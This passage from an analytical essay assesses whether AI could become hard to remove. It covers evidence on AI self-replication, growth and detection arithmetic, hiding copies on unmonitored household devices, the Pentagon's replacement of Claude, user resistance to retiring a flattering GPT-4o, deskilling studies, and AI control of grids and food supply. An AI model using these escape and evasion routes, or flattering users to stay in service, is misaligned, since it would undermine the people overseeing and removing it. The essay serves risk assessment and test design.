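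They classed the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative", which in their system means that the evidence is weak or conflicting, not that replication is unlikely. They had only two studies to judge. They considered the work by Pan and colleagues weak evidence that AI systems could replicate, and RepliBench weak evidence that they could not.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Pan and colleagues tested whether an AI could install a copy on a machine it could already use, while RepliBench also covered obtaining resources and remaining on a machine. An AI could be good at installing copies and still fail to keep them running. Uuk and colleagues point out that neither study showed sustained replication through a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

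Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so the verdict does not cover the tests by Palisade or Anthropic. Under their rules, the verdict becomes "weakly plausible" when weak evidence for an ability clearly outweighs weak evidence against it. The Palisade test would probably support that change, because its agents broke into machines and their copies made more copies. A stronger verdict would be hard to justify while the target machines have no real defences.

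Some companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. The Palisade results show that a private model could help an open-weight one spread, though the companies could argue that their private models have not copied their own weights in these tests.

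### How fast copies could multiply

If the number of copies doubles every T days, then after t days it is

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T),

where N(0) is the number at the start. Ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024, so copies increase about a thousandfold in 10T days and a millionfold in 20T days. Zhou and Freeman expect that an AI spreading across household devices might take days to double. If it took three days, one copy could become about a thousand in a month and a million in two months.

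If the number of copies doubles every T days, removing half of them every T days would keep the number constant. The table shows the effect of other removal rates, starting with 1,000 copies.

| Share removed in each doubling period | Change per period | Copies after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | 1,024,000 |
| 25% | × 1.5 | About 57,700 |
| 40% | × 1.2 | About 6,200 |
| 50% | × 1 | 1,000 |
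| 60% | × 0.8 | About 107 |
| 75% | × 0.5 | About 1 |

A small change in the removal rate therefore makes a large difference over time. Organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite. Suppose the copies doubled every three days and people removed half of them every 10 days. In 30 days, the number would double ten times and halve three times, so it would still grow 128-fold.

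Removing many copies at once may not be enough either. If a software update wiped out 99% of a million copies, 10,000 would remain. If those could still double every three days, there would be a million again in about 20 days. The update would have a lasting effect only if it also fixed the weakness that let the copies spread.

Growth stops when suitable machines run out. If 50,000 machines had both the right chips and a weakness the AI could exploit, one copy could spread to all of them in about 16 doublings. Each copy in the Palisade test took 30 to 60 minutes to make, so an AI that never failed could reach this limit within a day. Fast copying would then give it no further advantage, and the number of copies would depend on how long each one lasted.

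### Money, hardware and detection

An AI could rent machines legally if it had the money. Air and colleagues put the rent for the single chip that Qwen3.6-27B needs at $1–2 an hour, or about $9,000–18,000 a year. A thousand copies would cost $9–18 million a year. The larger Qwen model needs two chips of a more powerful type, which would cost $44,000–70,000 a year for each copy.

Copies would have to earn or steal this money. Copies that sold honest work would compete with models whose owners can offer contracts, customer support and legal liability. Stealing would give victims and banks a reason to look for them. Either way, they might need people to open accounts or rent servers, as Karnofsky suggested. The Palisade and Anthropic tests did not require an AI to earn anything.

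Stolen hardware costs the AI nothing, but the hardware's owner can take it back. Someone whose television box becomes slow may restart it, reset it or throw it away. The AI would have to survive these events, or copy itself again before they happened.

An AI's size also affects how easily people can detect it. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, a file of only 768 megabytes, on a cheap home computer that also controls the lights. The next table compares how long it would take to send that file and two larger models if each transfer used the connection's full capacity. The largest model's size assumes 5 trillion parameters at one byte each.

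| Model | File size | Home connection (100 megabits a second) | Data-centre connection (10 gigabits a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.77 GB | 1 minute | Less than 1 second |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 1.6 minutes |
| Model with 5 trillion parameters | 5,000 GB | 4.6 days | 67 minutes |

Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that transferring hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues add that transfers of this size are routine in organisations that work with AI, so they would stand out more at a bank than at an AI laboratory. A transfer to a television box would be less likely to be noticed, because hardly anyone monitors these devices. One of the experts interviewed by Live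 Science also said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself.

An AI that could not reach its own weights might try to recreate itself by training a new model on its own answers. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can replicate in principle, and can improve through selection, but concluded that replication by this method remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model.

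For now, an AI small enough to hide easily is likely to be weak, and a very capable one needs equipment that is scarce and easy to notice. But developers are making small models more capable, and a small model that could do what only the largest can do today would be much harder to contain.

### Would many weak copies have influence?

A million television boxes, divided into groups of 15 like those in the Anthropic experiment, could together write about 26,000 tokens a second. That is more than 2 billion tokens a day, enough for millions of fraudulent messages. But each group would take about three days to write 100,000 tokens. The boxes would therefore be better suited to simple jobs that can be split into many separate pieces than to one difficult job in which each step depends on the last.

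Small models also make basic mistakes. In Saxton's test, the model had a list of three devices it could control and an instruction to refuse requests for any other. It still produced a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. Running a thousand copies would not correct this error if they all made it. Karnofsky's 300 million copies were worrying because he assumed each could do skilled human work.

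Copies could help an AI stay in use if people already depended on it, but even capable copies would not make an AI hard to give up if nobody relied on them. If the owner retired the AI, a surviving copy might offer to keep doing the same work for customers who did not want to change. Copies could also interfere with equipment connected to the devices they ran on, or use stolen money to hire people. In these cases their influence would come from customers, equipment or money, so the number of copies would not measure it.

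### What a decisive test would require

A stronger test would place an AI on an isolated network built to resemble the real internet, with passwords, defensive software and staff trying to remove the AI. Researchers would not tell it where to find vulnerable machines. It would have to pay for hardware with money it earned inside the test, or take over machines whose simulated owners sometimes restarted or replaced them. The model making decisions would have to run on the machines it had acquired, without support from an outside server.

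The most useful measurement would be the average number of working successors each copy produced before people removed it. If that average stayed above one for several months, the population could sustain itself under those conditions, while an average that stayed below one would mean the copies eventually died out. Researchers should repeat the test with different defences, since an AI that survives against one inattentive employee may fail against a competent team.

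Researchers could test whether AI agents are inclined to replicate, as well as whether they are able to. They could give two groups of agents the same ordinary job and the opportunity to replicate, but order only one group to do so. If only the agents given the order copied themselves, the immediate concern would be people deliberately releasing such agents.

An isolated test network can't reproduce all the money, people and neglected devices outside it, and releasing a self-copying AI onto the real internet would be reckless. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may never be able to responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. Researchers could partly make up for this by placing monitored decoy machines on the internet and recording whether an AI tried to install itself on them. An attempt would show that a person or an AI had started spreading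 copies, but a lack of attempts would be weaker evidence that nobody had, because the copies might be on other machines.

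## Does dependence on an AI stop people from removing it?

An AI could be hard to remove even if it never left its owner's data centre. The owner would know where every copy was, but might keep them running because customers depend on them. Evidence on how well this dependence protects an AI comes from two removals in 2026, of Anthropic's Claude from the US Defense Department and of OpenAI's GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Further evidence comes from studies of whether people who work with AI lose the skills they would need without it.

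### When removal is worth its cost

If people weighed the decision carefully, they would remove an AI when the harm they expected from keeping it exceeded the removal cost. The expected harm is pL, where p is the probability that the AI causes a disaster and L is the size of the loss. If C is the removal cost, the rule is to remove the AI when

pL > C.

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion loss during the time people plan to use it. The expected harm is $5 billion. In year one, few organisations rely on the AI and removing it would cost $1 billion, so removal is worth it. By year four, the expected harm is still $5 billion, but removal would cost $10 billion, so it is no longer worth it.

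Removal is worth it only if p is greater than C/L, so people will tolerate a more dangerous AI as the removal cost rises. The table assumes the cost grows by the same percentage every year.

| Year | Removal cost | Smallest chance of disaster that justifies removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| 2 | $2.2 billion | 0.43% |
| 3 | $4.6 billion | 0.93% |
| 4 | $10 billion | 2% |

If people discovered the 1% risk in year three, it would still be just high enough for them to remove the AI. A year later, they would need evidence of a 2% risk to remove it.

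A fallback of trained staff and working older software changes the result. If it kept the removal cost at $2 billion, people could remove the AI in year four and come out $3 billion ahead, before subtracting the $600 million spent on maintaining the fallback for three years at $200 million a year. But nobody knows in year one whether the AI will turn out to be dangerous, so the fallback pays for itself only if there is at least a 20% chance that people will later discover a risk this large (20% of $3 billion is $600 million). It would be worth more if it also helped during ordinary breakdowns.

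Whether removal is worth the cost also depends on how many years people consider. If the AI had a 1% chance of causing the disaster in each of the next ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.6%, and the expected harm would be about $48 billion. Spending $10 billion to remove the AI would then be worthwhile. A manager who compared that cost with only one year's risk would keep the AI, and might make the same choice every year.

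Nobody can measure p this precisely, and the people making the decision may not be the ones who would suffer the loss. Estimates of C can also be wrong, especially when they come from people who don't want to lose the product.

### The Pentagon's order to drop Claude

Anthropic announced a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. According to Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude*, Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and staff quickly began using it to analyse information, plan operations and write software. Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

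The case is mainly a test of dependence, because Claude had little direct control over anything. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software and could not issue commands to weapons.

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon six months because it had already built Claude into military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

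The following week, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which federal rules define as a risk that an adversary could sabotage a system or use it to spy. Former defence officials objected that Congress had meant the designation for foreign adversaries, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). The dispute was about contract terms, not any harm Claude had done, so it can show whether a determined customer is able to remove an AI, but not whether evidence of danger would persuade a customer to try.

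Under an internal memo of 6 March, commanders had to remove Anthropic's products from systems that included nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, CBS News reported. Contractors had 180 days, until 2 September, to stop using them on Pentagon work. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Many exemptions would have been good evidence that dependence can stop a removal.

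Many users did not want to switch. In March, Reuters found that some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. But an official said that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

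Estimates of how long the change would take ranged from minutes to 18 months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple, and the magazine reported that it would take minutes. A contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, head of the security company RunSafe, said that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one.

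These estimates cover different parts of the job. An engineer can install a new model in minutes, but security officials must approve it, and developers must rebuild the tools that depended on the old one. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because many of Maven's workflows were built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

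Users also had to learn how the new model fails. People who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers to check, but Kahn warned Scientific American that they might keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. This problem is easy to miss because it would show up as errors in the work rather than as an expense.

### What happened when the deadline passed

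The Pentagon missed the original six-month deadline. By July it had set a new department-wide target of the end of September, but the Air Force's research laboratory was pressing its contractors to finish by 1 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to others. He said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that he expected the remaining classified work to move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

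A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said of Claude, "It's already been replaced", and added that the change had not affected operations. He listed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among the replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Anthropic's lawsuits did not stop the replacement. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, but could not punish Anthropic by labelling it a security risk or by telling contractors to avoid unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the blacklisting under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026) argued in November,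 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably grant one. A win for Anthropic could remove the label, but the Pentagon could still replace Claude.

Dependence therefore delayed the removal by weeks but did not prevent it. The longest forecasts also seem to have been too long, at least for Maven, which switched in less than half the time Saunders had said certification could take. Competition between suppliers made the switch easier. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the February order, and the Pentagon already planned to give xAI's Grok access to them.

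Michael and Sankar both had reasons to describe the change as painless. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar attributed Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models. Neither gave figures for mistakes or lost working time. There were some losses, since an official told Reuters in March that some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

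Another official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's general AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect AI to their email, so the comparison does not measure how disruptive removing Claude would be.

O'Brien and Toropin reported that the weapons maker Lockheed Martin expected the order to have little effect on its work because the company did not depend on any single supplier of language models. Michael later said that relying on one model was a mistake the Pentagon should have avoided even without the dispute. Using several models requires more testing and training, but it keeps each one easy to remove.

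The Pentagon could also order its staff to stop using an AI. But a government that wanted thousands of independent companies to drop one would have to persuade them or pass a law, and each company that delayed would gain an advantage over those that complied.

### GPT-4o and emotional attachment

People can resist losing an AI even when another one can do the same work. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Many users complained immediately. Some preferred GPT-4o's style or had built their working habits around it, and others described losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired the model.

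In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users excessively. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Training on user approval could therefore produce a model that users defend because it flatters them, even though it serves them badly. This could happen even if the model has no goal of staying in service.

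OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure probably understates how many wanted the model, since free users could not select it and paying users had to choose it over a newer default. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI retired the model anyway.

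Protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. The delay caused OpenAI few problems, because it could offer the old and new models together while most people moved to the new ones. The delay would have mattered much more if GPT-4o had been causing serious harm that only a complete withdrawal could stop.

OpenAI could also disappoint a small group of users without endangering its business. A company selling AI companions might earn nearly all its income from people attached to one character, so retiring the model behind that character could put it out of business. Removal would then hurt the company as well as its users. An outside authority would probably find it easier than the company to order the removal, though it would face the same protesters.

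### Do people lose the skills they would need?

People need to remember how to work without AI only if they give it up altogether, not if they switch to another one. How well they manage without it depends partly on how using AI has affected their skills.

The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and their doctors then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

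Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Examinations without AI | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Three months after AI arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

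The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the fall was real and AI caused it, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for the whole period, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier, more tired doctors might have missed more growths even if they had never used AI.

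Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may have become less attentive when the AI was off, rather than less able. The difference matters for removing the AI, because attention might return within days, while a lost skill could take months of practice to recover. A follow-up study could withdraw the AI for several months and record whether detection rates returned to their earlier level. It would need a comparison group whose workload changed in the same way.

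Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read its instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. A short exercise in which staff take over the controls from an AI might therefore make manual operation look more reliable than it is. Staff also need to practise working out what is happening and what to do next.

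Other experiments have studied people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics, some of them with AI. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers also did much better on the practice problems, and they scored about the same in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

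In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found a similar problem among adults. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who had it write all the code.

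The experiments on learners are stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, because the researchers randomly assigned people to use AI or not. The experiments also suggest a more lasting kind of dependence. An experienced doctor whose skills have weakened could take a refresher course, but a doctor who never learned to work without AI would have to start from the beginning. As experienced staff retire, people who never learned to work without AI could become the whole workforce, even if no individual has lost a skill.

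These studies measure individuals over hours or months, not whether a hospital or software company could keep working without AI. A hospital might make up for slightly worse detection by giving doctors more time for each examination, if it had enough doctors.

### Dependence on one model and on AI as such

The Pentagon could remove Claude because it had other AI models to use instead, and OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it had newer models to offer. Both cases are good evidence that organisations can end their dependence on one model. They are much weaker evidence about dependence on AI in general, which remains if people still need an AI model to do the work.

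Sankar gave an example of what the Pentagon would lose if it gave up all AI. According to Stan, he said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Assuming a 40-hour week, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. Sankar was promoting his company's software, so the true difference may be smaller. Even if it were a hundredfold, the Pentagon without AI would have to employ many more planners or carry out far fewer strikes.

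The Pentagon could also fall behind its rivals if it gave up AI and they didn't, even if its staff remembered every older method. That risk makes AI harder to remove. An agreement that all sides give up the same uses of AI would reduce the risk, if each side could check that the others were complying.

When another model takes over the work, the rule has to count the new model's risk too. Let p be the risk from the old model and p′ the risk from the new one. Switching is worth its cost only if

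(p − p′)L > C.

If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $500 billion, replacing it with one that has a 0.1% chance reduces the expected loss by $4.5 billion. A replacement with a 0.8% chance reduces it by only $1 billion. If both models have the same fault, switching doesn't reduce the expected loss, and people must either accept the risk or do the work without AI.

Attachment and loss of skill create different kinds of dependence. Someone who loved GPT-4o might reject every substitute, even though a rival could do the same work. A doctor who can no longer spot adenomas unaided needs help, but it doesn't have to come from a particular company. Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers would help the doctor change products but wouldn't restore the lost skill.

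Custom tools can blur the distinction. A company that could in principle change models easily might find that its agents work properly only with the old one. As with Maven, it can rebuild the tools if it has the time and people. Having another AI rebuild them makes switching easier, but the company learns nothing about how to manage without AI.

The Pentagon case also comes from an early stage of adoption. Anthropic met the Pentagon's requirements for classified work only in late 2024, after most staff had learned their jobs, so some could go back to Excel in 2026. People who had worked with AI for their whole careers might not have been able to. The same order would be much harder to carry out in 2046, particularly if it applied to all AI.

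### What would show that dependence had become irreversible?

Dependence on AI is in itself irreversible only if people could not restore essential work without it even with plenty of money and time. A sudden failure would not show whether this is the case. If every AI stopped tonight, a hospital might have to cancel most of its operations, but it might manage well if it had three years to prepare, because it could keep using AI while it trained staff and bought other equipment.

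Loss of skill usually slows recovery before making it impossible. For example, an industry might have 1,000 people who can do a job without AI, train nobody new, and lose 10% of them each year. The table shows how long it would take to rebuild the group if each person could then train one newcomer a year, and each newcomer could start teaching a year later.

| Years without training | People who still have the skill | Time needed to rebuild the group |
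|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 350 | About 1.5 years |
| 20 | About 120 | About 3 years |
| 40 | About 15 | About 6 years |

The calculation assumes that everyone with the skill is willing to teach and that enough people want to learn. Recovery would take longer if the work also needed factories or equipment that no longer existed. People might be able to relearn the job from records even after the last expert had retired, since people had worked it out once before. But six years could be far too long if the AI was already causing harm and people had to keep using it while they trained.

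The most convincing evidence of irreversible dependence would be a serious attempt to end it that failed. A government would have to give an industry enough money, legal authority and time to work without AI, and the industry would still have to be unable to provide an acceptable service. If the government refused to pay for the attempt, the refusal would show only that people preferred to keep the AI. They would still fail to remove it, as premise 5 predicts, but a later government could decide differently.

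Regular exercises without AI could give earlier warning. A hospital could treat a small share of its patients without AI for a month each year and record the delays, the mistakes and how many extra staff it needed. If results got worse each year despite more training, the hospital would have good reason to think it was losing the ability to work without AI. If results improved once staff had practised, the problem would be lack of practice. The exercises would need to switch off every AI involved, including those built into suppliers' software, because a hospital that turned off its own AI might still depend on the one that schedules its deliveries.

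Investigators should also test whether people can understand and repair software that AI has written, because it would keep running after the AI was gone and someone would have to maintain it. They could ask engineers to fix a serious fault without AI and measure how long it took. If competent teams repeatedly failed despite having good records and enough time, people would need AI even to build the systems meant to replace it.

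Results from one organisation would not show whether a whole society could stop depending on AI, because other organisations might still have the skills to work without it. If no hospital anywhere could work without AI, and funded attempts to set up one that could kept failing, it would be reasonable to conclude that the dependence had become irreversible.

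## How much of energy, food and other infrastructure does AI control?

So far, AI mostly advises the people who run energy, food and other infrastructure. Power companies and food distributors may rely on it for decisions while staff and older software still run the equipment, much as the Pentagon came to depend on Claude for planning and analysis although Claude could not command weapons. Where software operates equipment by itself, it is usually a narrow program built for one job, or conventional software with no AI. Relying on AI for decisions is not enough to support the argument's third premise, which is that AI gains a hold on the systems people need to live.

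### Four levels of control

A waterworks could give an AI any of four levels of control over its pumps:

1. The AI advises. It recommends pump settings, and an operator decides whether to enter them.
2. The AI acts unless a person objects. It changes the settings after five minutes unless the operator cancels the change.
3. The AI acts alone within fixed limits. It adjusts the pumps without asking, as long as the water pressure stays in a range that engineers chose.
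4. The AI sets the limits. It decides what range of pressure is safe.

Cooling at Google's data centres moved from level 1 to level 3 in two years. In 2016, a program from the company's DeepMind laboratory recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to use them. By 2018, the program was adjusting the equipment itself within safety limits set by staff, who could take back control at any time. It was a narrow program that could only manage cooling, not a general AI.

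An AI's formal level can understate its control. At level 2, an operator who has to check 30 sites every five minutes has ten seconds for each, which may be too little time to find a mistake. Even at level 1, people may stop checking. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a review of 74 studies from health care, aviation and the military. The review found that people oversee decisions less well once an automated system has given them an answer.

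Limits that are safe for one machine may not be safe for many. A battery that can supply 100 megawatts cannot do much harm to a grid that supplies 50,000. A hundred such batteries controlled by the same AI model could together withdraw 10,000 megawatts of supply, a fifth of the total.

Level 4 could arise without anyone planning it if one program works out the limits and another acts within them. Some grid operators already use software that uses weather data to estimate how much power a line can carry, since wind cools the wires. The software that schedules power stations then treats the estimate as a limit. Engineers still set the most important limit, which is how hot the wires may get. If an AI set that maximum temperature too, the system would be at level 4.

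### How operators balance a power grid

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce very nearly what customers use at every moment. In North America, the current should complete 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and this frequency falls. If nothing else responds, it falls at a rate of

f₀ΔP / (2HS),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortage of power and S is the total capacity of the generators that are running. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose a grid has 100,000 megawatts of capacity running and H is 4 seconds. If a 1,000-megawatt power station fails, the frequency falls by 0.075 hertz a second. It would reach 59.5 hertz in about seven seconds, and at around that level automatic switches in much of North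 America start disconnecting customers.

No person could respond quickly enough, so several kinds of equipment and software share the work. In the first seconds, devices on each generator sense that it is slowing down and feed it more steam, gas or water. Every few seconds, a central program called automatic generation control corrects what remains. It calculates an error for its region,

E = ΔT + βΔf,

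where ΔT is how far the region's exports of power are from the plan, Δf is how far the frequency is from 60 hertz, and β converts hertz into megawatts. If exports are 50 megawatts too low, the frequency is 0.02 hertz too low and β is 2,000, then E is −90, and the program tells power stations to produce 90 megawatts more.

About every five minutes, dispatch software chooses the cheapest combination of power stations that can meet demand without overloading any line. A day ahead, operators use a forecast to decide which stations should be ready to run.

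Power grids depended on automatic control long before modern AI, and no control room could go back to balancing one by hand. Governors and automatic generation control follow formulas that engineers wrote decades ago, and dispatch software solves a well-defined mathematical problem. Engineers can inspect the formulas and know that the same inputs will always produce the same commands, but they could do neither with a general AI in the same job.

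### Where power companies use AI

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, by Wilden (2026), describes two main uses of AI, forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone images for trees that threaten its lines, and that Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses it to look for faults before they affect customers. It also reports that the utility National Grid uses GridCARE to find room on its network for large new customers. Engineers normally do this with connection studies, which simulate whether a new factory or data centre would overload any equipment.

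| Use | What the software produces | Level | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and weather forecasts | Expected demand, wind and sunshine | 1 | Narrow |
| Maintenance and tree clearance | A list of places to inspect | 1 | Mostly narrow |
| Connection studies | An estimate of spare capacity | 1 | Narrow |
| Charging and trading for large batteries | Commands and market bids | 3 | Narrow |
| Second-by-second balancing | Commands to power stations | 3 | Conventional software, no AI |

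A forecast can have more effect than its place at level 1 suggests. If dispatch software uses the forecast automatically, a 1% error on a 50,000-megawatt grid changes planned generation by 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. However, a forecasting AI could not mislead operators for long, because they can compare its prediction with real demand within minutes. Errors in the connection study for a new data centre could go unnoticed for years, until somebody builds it.

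Several things keep general AI from controlling infrastructure. Wilden reports that uneven results and results that nobody can audit limit wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI had used or why it had acted. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite Energy Department researchers' warning that large general models can give varying outputs unless developers take precautions. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners advised operators not to let language models make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

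In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that these barriers are weakening. He writes that factories, grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles to controlling physical processes, and that some companies are exploring agents for wind, solar and battery farms. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment. He does not say how many companies are doing this or what their agents are allowed to do, so his account is good evidence that interest is growing but does not show how much equipment AI controls.

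Adoption figures can mislead. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) states that 60% of US critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI, but the article it cites is about AI for cybersecurity. A water company that uses AI to spot suspicious emails would count as an adopter, even if no AI could control its pumps.

The US government is encouraging wider use of AI in infrastructure. Its AI plan of July 2025 told infrastructure operators to use AI in their daily work, according to the American Security Project. In September 2026, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of building AI into critical infrastructure to improve its security, but urged chief executives to monitor their AI agents (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). A security agent may need permission to disconnect a hacked computer. If that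 computer runs a water pump, the agent has some control of the water supply, even though its owner bought it for security.

### From the farm to the shop

Several automated systems can help grow a lettuce and get it to a shop. On the farm, satellite navigation steers the tractor, and a machine with cameras may pick out seedlings to remove or weeds to spray. The shop's software forecasts sales and orders more lettuce. At the distributor's warehouse, another program tells workers or robots which boxes to collect and in what order.

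| Stage | System | Level | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Camera-guided thinning or spraying | 3, in a field the farmer chooses | Narrow |
| Ordering | Automatic orders based on a sales forecast | 2 if a manager reviews them, otherwise 3 | Narrow |
| Warehouse | Robots that store and fetch goods | 3 | Narrow |
| Shop | Language-model assistant for staff | 1 | General |

Much like grid dispatch, the ordering software feeds a forecast into a fixed rule. A simple version orders enough to cover expected sales until the delivery arrives, plus a safety margin, minus what the shop already has. If a shop expects to sell 40 lettuces a day, waits two days for deliveries, wants 20 spare and has 50 in stock, it orders 80 + 20 − 50 = 50 lettuces. AI may improve the estimate of 40, but the rest is arithmetic that a manager could do on paper for one product. Repeating it every day for 30,000 products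 requires a computer, but ordinary software can do it without AI.

Manufacturers can also control farm machinery. In 2022, after Russian troops took tractors from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine, someone disabled them remotely. The case involved no AI, but an AI that gained access to such a system could stop machines on many farms without being installed on any of them.

There is little evidence that general AI controls any large part of the food supply. The best-documented automation uses narrow programs, while retailers have mainly described general AI as an assistant for shoppers, staff and suppliers. Food companies may use more general AI than they disclose, and New York's new AI reporting rules cover electricity, gas and water but not food companies.

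### What happened when a food distributor lost its software

United Natural Foods, which supplies about 30,000 shops and other customers in North America, discovered intruders in its computer network on 5 June 2025. It shut down some systems to contain the attack, which disrupted orders and deliveries. Within days, Whole Foods, its largest customer, had empty shelves. United Natural Foods shipped what it could by other methods, and had its main electronic ordering and invoicing systems working again by late June. It later estimated that it had lost $350–400 million in sales, equal to four to five days of normal sales.

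How soon a shelf empties depends on the stock and on how much staff can still deliver. If a shop has enough of a product for S days and deliveries fall to a fraction m of normal, the stock lasts

S / (1 − m)

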